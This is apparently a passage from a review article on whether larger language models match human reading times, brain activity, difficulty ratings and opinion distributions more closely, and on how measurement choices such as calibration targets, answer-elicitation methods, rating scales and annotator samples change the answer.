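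In early work with small models, the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite with 17 base models of 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories at their own pace and ten who read newspaper editorials in front of an eye tracker. In each of the three model families, surprisal from the smallest model predicted reading times best, and larger models did steadily worse.

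The larger models predicted certain words too well to match how long people take to read them. After "Elvis", a model trained on enough text can give "Presley" a probability close to 1. People still need time to read the name, probably because it brings associations to mind. Oh and Schuler cite studies in which people took longer to process names than common nouns such as "singer".

An example with invented numbers shows how this worsens the fit. Suppose readers spend an extra 20 milliseconds on "Presley" and also on the word "might" in another sentence. A small model gives each word a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits, so a rate of 5 milliseconds per bit predicts both times exactly. A larger model gives "Presley" a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits, but still gives "might" 1/16. The best single rate (by least squares) is now 6 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 12 milliseconds for "Presley" and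 24 for "might". Both reading-time predictions are now wrong, even though the larger model predicts the text better.

Oh and Schuler found that the reading times predicted from larger models were too short for names, other nouns and adjectives, and too long for some function words, such as "might" and conjunctions.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, traced the problem to rare words. They sorted the words in four sets of reading data into fifths by frequency, and in every set the disadvantage of larger models was greatest for the rarest fifth. They also followed the Pythia models through training. Learning to predict rare words improved the fit to reading data at first, but after about 1,000 training steps the fit began to get worse, and faster for larger models. Those steps covered about two billion tokens,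 less than 1% of the training data, and after them more training data had the same effect as more parameters.

### Word pairs, and a Chinese novel

Readers may also use less of the context than a large model does. The eyes rest on a word for less than 250 milliseconds on average, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the next eye movement. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that this leaves too little time to work out what the sentence so far means. Readers would then often have to rely on something simpler, such as which word usually follows the last one. An n-gram model predicts words this way, by counting how often short sequences of words occur.

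In data from people who read 55 short passages, the frequencies of single words and word pairs generally tracked reading times best, and the frequencies of longer sequences tracked them progressively less well. Michaelov and Levy then compared three families of language models at many points in their training. The more a model's surprisal resembled that of a word-pair model, the more closely it tracked how long readers first spent on each word. The two correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 in every family and in both sets of reading data. But many of the data points come from the same models at successive stages of training, so anything else that rises and then falls during training would also produce a high correlation.

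In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese text and compared them with eye-tracking data from Chinese readers for three kinds of material. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of total reading time, averaged over the later part of training. The rows have different numbers of observations, so figures can be compared only within a row.

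| Improvement in fit, by parameters | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedic passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel, although the gains had almost stopped by the largest size. The largest model did far worse than the smallest on the encyclopedic passages. Results on news fell in between for total reading time, but the two largest models did worst for the time readers first spent on a word.

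The word-pair explanation does not account for this difference. As the largest model trained, its resemblance to three-word statistics fell by the same amount on the novel and on the news. But its fit to total reading time fell 3% from its peak on the novel and 24% on the news. Genre might matter, but Zhu and colleagues had only one novel, so they could not separate the effect of genre from that of the novel's other features. In English, Oh and colleagues found that larger models did worse on reading data from an Agatha Christie novel. The effect of model size on the fit to reading times is therefore well established for English, but it is not universal.

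### Brain scans and backward eye movements

The same pattern appears in brain activity. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested 17 models on two datasets from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In one dataset, 78 people listened to stories, and in the other, a much smaller group read short passages. In both, surprisal from larger models predicted activity in the brain's language areas less well. The trend was less regular than for reading times, and in the smaller dataset it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers averaged the signals over participants.

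Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (*Nature Computational Science*, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. Their data came from about 50 people who read five science articles in a scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. Instead of surprisal, they used the models' attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier word as it processes the current one. They tested how well these weights predicted brain activity and which earlier words readers looked back at.

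Both predictions improved with model size, from the GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters, to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion parameters did about as well as their base models. Both results also held for people who listened to a Chinese audiobook.

These findings can both be true because surprisal, which comes from the model's final output, predicts how long readers spend on a word, while attention, which is internal to the model, predicts where they look back. A large model may predict "Presley" far more easily than a reader does and still connect "he" with the same earlier name as the reader does.

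Larger models also have an advantage in the attention study that they lack in the surprisal studies. Surprisal is one number per word for a model of any size. Attention weights come from many parallel units called heads, and Gao, Ma and colleagues gave the regression a separate predictor for each head in a layer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32 heads per layer, and the 65-billion one has 64. A regression with more predictors can fit better even if the extra heads are no more human-like. Testing on sentences left out of the fitting reduces this problem but does not remove it.

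Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, show that the concern is serious. They studied vectors, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, which are longer in larger models. They used untrained networks of the same sizes, up to 66 billion parameters, to measure how much the extra length helps by itself. Once they corrected for this, vectors from larger models predicted both reading times and brain activity less well. Nobody has shown that the same correction would reverse the attention result. The GPT-2 models have 12 to 25 heads per layer and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted backward eye movements, so extra heads do not always improve the fit.

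Another way to reconcile the findings is to look at the predictions a model makes partway through its processing. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the output of any layer into word probabilities as if it were the last. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, did this for 21 models. Surprisal from the inner layers of larger models predicted human data at least as well as surprisal from smaller models.

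The best layer depended on how quickly people responded. When people read a set of stories at their own pace, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit by 23.6 on average, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. In a slower task with the same stories, where people chose which of two words continued the sentence, the first fifth improved the fit by only 1.6 and the last fifth by 31.8. A large model may therefore form a rough prediction like the one that guides readers' eyes, then refine it in later layers until it is better than a reader's.

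However, the researchers picked the best layer separately for each dataset, and larger models usually have more layers to pick from. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) tested more strictly whether layers matter, using text left out of the fitting. It measured how deep in the network the prediction of each word changes most. Readers spent longer on words whose predictions settled late than on equally surprising words whose predictions settled early. Including this depth clearly improved predictions of reading time when all the data were pooled, but the improvement varied so much between datasets that its average across them was not distinguishable from zero.

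### Which questions people find hard

Teachers and test designers need to know how hard a question is for students, and they usually find out by trying it on hundreds of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 4,000 questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models saw each question with its correct answer. A model scored 1 if it ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty as the students' results, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

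The models' average score was 0.28. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 scored 0.34. The models agreed more with one another than with the students. The advanced models agreed with one another most, and they also tended to rate questions as too easy.

The larger model did better in all five cases where Li and colleagues tested two sizes from the same generation, although they conclude that making models larger does not reliably help. Qwen2.5's score, for example, rose from 0.24 with 7 billion parameters to 0.35 with 32 billion. Scores decline only among the most capable models, such as GPT-5 and the reasoning model o4-mini.

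The researchers also had the models take the exams:

| | Medical | English reading | SAT verbal | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | 70.4% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 32.2% |
| Easiest third for students: share that most models failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The difference between models and students here is almost entirely that the models do better. Most models solve most of the hard medical questions, so you can't tell much about how hard a question is for students from whether a model gets it right. Telling the models to answer as weak students helped little, typically changing their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

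A model's internal state nevertheless contains much information about what people find hard. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) fitted linear probes for 60 models to problems whose difficulty was known from people's results. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. On new problems, the best probe's ranking had a correlation with the human ranking of 0.88 for competition mathematics and 0.81 for competition programming. The correlation was higher for larger models, and a tenfold increase in parameters closed about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation for mathematics and 14% for programming.

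For one set of school mathematics problems, the difficulty ratings were based on the success rates of language models instead of people. The best correlation on this set was only 0.58, and model size helped less. The problems were also different, so the source of the ratings may not be the only reason for these weaker results.

The probes were trained on hundreds of human ratings, while the models that Li and colleagues tested were given none. A high correlation therefore shows that a model's internal values contain information about difficulty, but not that the model uses it when someone asks how hard a question is. The objection about extra predictors also applies here, because a probe can draw on more internal values in a larger model.

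Longer reasoning can make the problems that are hard for a model differ more from those that are hard for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found this in *GPT-OSS-20B*, an open reasoning model, which began to solve problems that people find hard as it reasoned for longer. It still wrote more on problems that were harder for people, so the length of its reasoning was a better guide to human difficulty than to its own chance of success.

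Weaker reasoning models can still struggle on the same tasks as people. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and models on code deliberately made hard to read. Across tasks, the accuracy of four reasoning models with at most 7 billion parameters correlated with people's accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47. The correlations were close to zero for models tuned for instructions or for coding.

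### Better than people, or wrong where people are right

On difficult sentences, a model can surpass people at one task and share their mistakes on another. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven types of sentence. Four types were "garden-path" sentences, which at first lead readers to a wrong interpretation. For example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" was followed by the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" The sentence does not say that he did, but many people answer yes. The other three types strain readers' memory or contain several negations.

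People answered 26% of the questions about garden-path sentences correctly and 32% of the questions about the other sentence types. They saw one word at a time and had five seconds to answer, so the test was harder than ordinary reading. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored 94% on the other types but 47% on garden-path sentences. At high reasoning effort, its garden-path score rose to about 88%.

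Some larger models became more like people by making the same mistake. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters got 45% of the garden-path questions right, about what guessing would give. The 14-billion version got only 20% right, apparently because it adopted the misleading interpretation, as people do. The effect of size was not consistent across all the models.

Larger models also matched people's order of difficulty for the seven types more closely, with a correlation of up to 0.93. People do better on simpler versions of the same sentences, but this difference often disappeared in the strongest models because they answered both versions almost perfectly. A model can therefore match people's order of difficulty while making very few errors.

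Mistakes on easy tasks are more worrying for users. The best-known study of them, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Questions that were easier for people were also easier for the models, but people could not rely on the answers at any level of difficulty. Larger models with further training were less likely to decline to answer and more likely to give plausible but wrong answers, and people who checked the answers often missed the errors.

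Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to fail less often on easy tasks. The exams that Li and colleagues used had hardly any easy questions that most models got wrong. But that measure would miss a mistake that only one or two models make, which matters because a user normally relies on a single model.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests individual models more strictly, by rewording instructions or changing them slightly. A model passes only if it follows all ten versions of an instruction. GPT-5 was the most reliable, but it still scored 18.3% below its ordinary accuracy, and the largest drop for any model was 61.8%. Larger and newer models generally did better. Training also mattered, since Llama 3.3 scored 71.0 and Llama 3.1 only 57.1, though both have 70 billion parameters.

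Rare mistakes can produce a drop like GPT-5's. If a model failed on 2% of the versions of an instruction, independently, it would follow all ten only 82% of the time. Someone who tries an instruction once and sees it work would probably not suspect that a slightly different wording could fail.

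## How does the choice of measurement change the answer?

The same set of models can appear to come closer to human judgement with scale, or not to change at all, depending on how researchers measure the gap. The result can change with what counts as a match, how researchers obtain the models' answers, which people they compare the models with, and what else differs between the large and small models.

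### Majority vote or full distribution

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers have to decide which answers count as right. When people disagree, they often use the majority answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this penalises a model whose probabilities correctly match the split in people's answers.

Suppose people split 60/40 on every question. A model that reproduces the split gives the majority answer a probability of 60%. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is |1 − 0.6| = 0.4. A model that is always certain of the majority answer is also 100% accurate, but its ECE is 0. Total variation distance ranks the two models in the opposite order.

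Baan and colleagues showed the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A predictor that copied the people's answers exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a small model trained for the task. The effect would be smaller on most data, because ChaosNLI consists of items on which earlier labellers had disagreed.

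The researchers then adjusted RoBERTa's temperature. Its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from people's answers only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment made the model less confident in general, so it made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

Collecting more data does not solve this. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, simulated a model that always gives the right probability and scored it against labels rounded to yes or no. Its ECE was 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases. The error comes from the rounding, not from ECE itself. Suppose we score the 60/40 model against one randomly chosen person per question instead of the majority. Its top answer is then right 60% of the time, so its ECE approaches 0 with enough questions, while the ECE of the fully certain model approaches 0.4. Tests with factual answers, such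 as MMLU, do not have this problem.

The choice of target can also reverse a verdict on how to train a model. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a model with 86 million parameters on ChaosNLI, either on the majority answers or on the full split of the 100 people:

| | Trained on majority answers | Trained on full splits |
|---|---|---|
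| ECE against the majority (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence from people's answers (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Correlation between the model's entropy and people's | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Kohli also tried label smoothing as a cheap substitute for 100 annotators. It spreads the same fixed share of the probability evenly over the options on every item. At its best setting, this achieved more than half of the improvement in KL divergence, but the correlation in the last row never rose above 0.49. The model had become less confident on every item without learning which items divide people. A lower average distance from people is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify the items on which they disagree.

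### Token probabilities or written answers

When Meister and colleagues asked models to predict the opinions of particular groups, they obtained the predictions in several ways. They read the token probabilities of the answer letters, with and without a temperature correction, asked for a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and asked for percentages. The method made a large difference to the average total variation distance from people:

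| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.455 | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.296 | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| 30 simulated answers | 0.318 | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Written percentages | 0.291 | 0.229 | 0.244 |

An even guess scored 0.363. All three models did worse than that when measured by uncorrected token probabilities, and better when measured by written percentages. The choice of measurement also changes the order of the models. GPT-4 looks less like people than the weaker GPT-3.5 in the first row and more like them in every other row, so a researcher could have concluded that GPT-4 was either closer to human judgement than GPT-3.5 or further from it, depending on the measurement.

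*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that token probabilities, after calibration on survey data, gave the closest match in 10 of 24 settings, so written percentages are not always the best method.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, argue that written percentages show what a model knows about a group's opinions, while token probabilities show how the model would answer. They told three open models to respond as typical members of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest written percentage was not the one with the highest token probability.

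The written percentages matched people's answers better overall than the token probabilities did, because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. Average normalised entropy was 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities. The two methods were about equally good at identifying people's favourite answer.

A model can also score misleadingly well by spreading its prediction almost evenly over the options. When Olmo 3.1 was not told to imitate any country, the percentages it wrote matched Mongolia's answers second best among the 66 countries, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Both the model's percentages and Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options. A ranking of countries by this score therefore partly reflects how evenly each country's answers are spread, rather than how well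 the model knows the country.

The better method depends on what a researcher wants to know. Someone forecasting a poll needs the model's best estimate, so percentages make sense. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot will respond to users needs its actual answers. Token probabilities of answer letters are only a rough guide to these answers, because users usually read free text, which the STAR study of advice recorded. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. On average, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 72% to 96%, but increased the distance from people from 0.29 to 0.34. Researchers calculate this average themselves, so it describes neither the answers the model would give nor its best estimate.

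The method can also change the apparent effect of size. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on 88,910 multiple-choice questions. They turned every answer option into a statement and checked which one each model gave the highest probability per token, then also asked the models the questions directly. Accuracy on the probability test rose slowly with size and soon levelled off, while accuracy on the direct questions rose sharply. Small models often did better on the probability test, but large ones did far better when asked directly.

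The difference seems to depend on whether a model can see the options and compare them, not simply on whether the test uses probabilities or text. In a control test with 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues showed each model the question and its options but scored the options by probability. Accuracy improved with size much as it did with ordinary questions.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that larger models do better partly because they use the answer format better. This is plausible, but the probability of a statement may also be a poor measure of knowledge. A model might assign a higher probability to "The capital of Australia is Sydney" than to the true version just because people write about Sydney more often. The questions also had correct answers, so the result might not hold for questions about opinions. Still, it is a reason for caution about SimBench, where base models gained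 less from size than tuned ones but also answered by a different method.

### Rating scales and prompt formats

Even the range of a rating scale affects how closely models agree with people. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models each score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items included summaries, chatbot replies and possibly toxic statements. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher, even if both rank the items in the same order.

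Agreement between the models' average scores and people's average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Raters could use fractions, so the shorter scale was no less precise. With 150 items, the difference between 0–5 and 0–100 is too small to mean much. The lower agreement on 0–10 is more convincing, because five of the six models agreed least with people on that scale.

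Whether a larger model looks better can depend on the rating scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with people more than the far smaller Mistral 7B did on a 0–5 scale (0.696 against 0.596), but Mistral agreed with them slightly more on a 0–100 scale (0.643 against 0.624).

No single scale was best for every task either. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for chatbot replies and on the 0–100 scale for how similar two sentences are. Agreement also varied widely between tasks, despite the overall figure of 0.853. On the 0–5 scale, it was below 0.6 for three of the six tasks.

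Some of those differences come from the measure. The average gap between models and people was 8.5% of the 0–5 scale for chatbot replies and 10.2% for sentence similarity, so by that measure the models did better on the replies. But they did better on similarity by intraclass correlation (0.905, compared with 0.517 for the replies), which compares the size of the disagreement with how much the items differ. An error of half a point is enough to confuse good replies with bad ones if nearly every reply deserves about a 4, but it hardly matters if the items range from 0 to 5.

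The layout of a question can have an even larger effect. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, gave models 400 rules of thumb about social and moral behaviour and asked how many people would agree with each. The five options ran from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers listed the options alone, with descriptions, or with descriptions in a table. Averaged over the four sources of the rules, the models' distance from people's most common answer, in steps along the scale, was:

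| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options alone | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| With descriptions | 2.46 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| With descriptions in a table | 1.29 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

When the prompt gave only the options, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters made no improvement, but going to 405 billion helped. When the prompt included descriptions, nearly all of the improvement came from the step from 8 to 70 billion. The smallest model's poor result with descriptions was probably due to misreading the format rather than to its moral views, so a study that used only that prompt would have greatly exaggerated the effect of size on moral judgement.

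### How many people

If a population splits evenly between answers A and B, ten people drawn at random from it will often split six to four or seven to three. On average, the share who choose A will differ from 50% by 12 percentage points, so a model that predicts the population perfectly will have an average distance of 0.12 from the ten people's split.

Small samples also hide differences between models. Suppose one model correctly predicts an even split and another predicts 60/40, so that its true distance is 0.10. Their expected distances from a sample of people are:

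| | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts 50/50 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| Model that predicts 60/40 | 0.148 | 0.101 |

With ten people per question, a real difference of 0.10 between the models shrinks to 0.025. Asking more questions would make the averages more precise, but the difference would still be too small, because distances are never negative and so the errors don't cancel out. A study with few people per question can therefore make a real improvement with size look like almost none. STAR asked ten people about each dilemma, but this problem affects it less, because chance alone would rarely make an evenly divided group look as united as the models' answers were.

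Disagreement among annotators also limits how often a model can predict a single label correctly. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, cannot be removed.

Such errors are easier to interpret when expressed as a number of people. If h is the share of people who choose each answer to a question, the expected squared error of m randomly chosen people is (1 − Σh²)/m. With a 60/40 split, that is 0.48/m. A model that always gives the majority answer has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so it estimates the split as well as 0.48/0.32 = 1.5 people would. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) applied this measure to 32 models that each gave one answer per item in ChaosNLI. Together, the models estimated the human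 split about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 people would, depending on the task. The paper estimates that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth at most four people, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

The unit is easy to understand, but an uninformed guess can still score well on it. On the 60/40 question, a prediction of 50/50 has a squared error of only 0.02, so it counts as 24 people. A study that reports a model's score in people should also report the score of an even guess.

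### Which people

Even a large sample gives a different answer if it contains different people. The clearest case involves SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had six Qwen2.5 models rate the same summaries and calculated how well their ratings correlated with each group's:

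| Average correlation | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With experts | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| With crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The experts' ratings place larger models much closer to people, apart from a dip at 3 billion parameters, but the crowdworkers' ratings show no improvement from a 64-fold increase in size.

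The crowdworkers and the experts seem to have rated different things. The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which of 16 systems wrote it, while the experts' scores did depend on the system. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the largest model did. Random clicking by the crowdworkers does not fit the data, because each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others'.

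Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts also rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which brought their scores closer together. Neither group is necessarily right, but the experts' ratings are the better target for choosing the best summarisation system, because the other group's ratings do not distinguish between the systems.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), a separate analysis of the summaries, found that the newer models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 also agreed with the experts more than with the crowdworkers on every quality except fluency. On fluency, both models and the crowdworkers had negative agreement with the experts. The pattern also appeared outside summaries, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where models and crowdworkers labelled texts from 14 published papers.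 The models' agreement with the papers' original human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the crowdworkers, and was higher in 11 of the 14 papers.

The age and income of the people a model is compared with also matter, at least on moral questions. Galarnyk and colleagues compared 11 models with different groups among 100 American annotators. Nine models came closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. The researchers also conclude that models are closer to people with higher incomes. Eight models came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three came closest to those earning under $30,000. The groups within a sample of 100 are small, so the result for age is more convincing than the one for income.

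### What "larger" compares

Small and large models usually differ in much more than size. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) used the size of 92 open models and the amount of text they were trained on to predict their performance on standard tests. Adding other features, such as the mix of training data, improved the predictions by 3–28%. Models trained on more web text tended to be less truthful. If a company's larger models are also trained on a different mix of data, a study could easily mistake the effect of the data for an effect of size.

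Comparing models within one family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of how compression damages small models, points out that even open releases often include only the weights and architecture. Outsiders then can't tell whether the larger versions were also trained on more text or with more computation per parameter.

The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison, because all sizes were trained on the same collection of text. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared their predictions with the words people chose to complete sentences. The closest match came from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, although the largest has 12 billion. That model was trained on a copy of the text with duplicates removed, so it differs from some of the others in data as well as size.

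With identical training data, a comparison can still be unfair if researchers apply the same correction to every model. Linguists ask people how natural a sentence sounds and compare the ratings with the probability a model gives the sentence. Length and rare words lower that probability without making a sentence sound much worse. A common correction, called SLOR, is

(p − u) / length

where p is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the sentence, and u is the logarithm of the probability it would have if only the overall frequency of each word mattered.

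Suppose two ten-word sentences sound equally natural, but the second contains rarer words, which lower its u by 10. For a small model, the rare words lower p by 8. A larger model predicts them better from the context, so its p falls by only 5. The second sentence's SLOR is higher by (−8 + 10)/10 = 0.2 for the small model and (−5 + 10)/10 = 0.5 for the larger one, when the difference should be zero. The correction is too strong for both models, and the error is greater for the larger one.

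Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced SLOR with

(p − βu + γ) / length

They estimated β and γ separately for each model from people's ratings and tested the result on other sentences, using 1,450 sentences in all. In the example, β would be 0.8 for the small model and 0.5 for the larger one. The actual estimates followed this pattern, and in the Pythia family β was below 1 at every size and generally lower for larger models. γ was positive, which means that simply dividing by length corrects too much.

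The new formula raised the correlation with people's ratings by up to 0.17, and the gains were largest for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models. For these models, it closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between two groups of people. SLOR, the standard correction, had therefore understated how much larger models improve. Larger models need less correction because they are better at predicting rare words, but this also makes them worse at predicting how long people take to read those words.

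### What a sound study should report

A study of whether larger models come closer to people should report:

- **The target.** If people disagree, a score against the majority needs a distance from the full distribution beside it.
- **The method.** Every model should answer in the same way, and a second method or prompt format would show whether the effect of size depends on the first.
- **The scale and the separate results.** An average over all tasks can hide the ones where agreement is poor.
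- **The people.** Readers need to know who they were and how many answered each question. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three annotators for deciding whether a model can replace them. Measuring disagreement takes more, and *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarisation improved little beyond about 20 per item.
- **Reference scores.** These include an even guess, the majority answer and a second sample of people, all scored like the model.
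- **Everything else that differs between the models.** This means the amount and type of training text, the later training stages and any correction to the scores. If the developer has not published these details, the study should describe its result as a difference between models, not as an effect of size.

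## Is the remaining gap structural or a matter of engineering?

Developers have narrowed several parts of the gap by targeting them directly, though mostly in small models and often with drawbacks. Whether the rest is structural depends on which of three things "structural" means. A gap may result from the training objective and last until developers change that objective. It may shrink with scale, but so slowly that closing it by scaling would be too expensive. Or no method may be able to remove it.

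### Arguments that the gap is structural

Rewards that score one answer at a time usually favour giving the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, so a larger model trained on them would still not reproduce a 60/40 split among people. But this results from the choice of reward, which developers can change. If the reward for an answer fell as the model gave it more often, always giving that answer would no longer be the best policy.

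Scale alone does little to close some gaps, such as the distance between models' choices and people's average choices in the Moral Machine, or the excess randomness of models' long prose. But a gap that closes slowly with scale is not necessarily permanent. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could lose the excess randomness without assigning lower probability to what people write, although nobody could run their method as it stands.

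When people disagree, no single answer matches everyone. This makes some gap unavoidable only for a model that must give one answer without knowing who is asking. A model that gives a distribution of answers can match the split, and a model that knew enough about each person could give each of them the answer they would choose.

Knowledge sets a firmer limit on agreement, because when most people get a factual question wrong, no answer can be both correct and the one most people give. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that differences between human and model judgements may be harmful, neutral or even positive, since people have biases too. A model that knows the right answer could still predict people's mistakes when a teacher or researcher asks for them.

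### Rewarding the right mix of answers

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a language model with a reward that depended on how often it gave each answer. Before this training, the model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, could describe most of the distributions it was given but could not sample from them. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. Larger models without this training did no better.

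Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Scoring the group as a whole would not work, because every answer would get the same reward and none would be above average. Arabi and colleagues therefore gave each answer its own reward:

2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

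Suppose the target is 60% A and 40% B, and a group of 11 answers contains ten As and one B. For each A, nine of the other ten answers are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.6. For the B, none of the others is B, so its reward is 2 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.8. Training makes B more likely until the answers are close to 60/40.

The researchers used this reward to train the model on two tasks, with the correct percentages in the prompt: drawing balls from an urn, and answering opinion questions as people in a given country would. They measured how much further the model's answers were from these percentages than the same number of perfect random draws would be. Training removed 80–92% of this excess distance on new prompts for the same tasks, and 61–72% on a task the model had not trained on, about the book preferences of demographic groups. The reduction was still 56–69% when the prompts for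 the first two tasks left out the percentages and the model had to infer them from the country or the contents of the urn, so the model had learned more than how to copy numbers from a prompt.

Transfer was weaker in a separate experiment with mathematical distributions. On five families of distributions that were not in the training data, the method removed only 36% of the excess distance. All the tasks had a limited set of possible answers, so the results may not hold for free-text advice.

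Each training run took just one to three hours on a single processor, and the opinion training lowered the model's MMLU score by only 2.1 points. In the experiment with mathematical distributions, ordinary next-token training towards the same targets lowered the score by 10 points, while the new reward hardly changed it.

Raising the temperature takes fewer resources but is less effective. Even the best temperature for each new mathematical distribution removed only 19% of the excess distance. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that a higher temperature also makes invalid words more likely. Each one remains improbable, but there are so many that their combined probability grows quickly.

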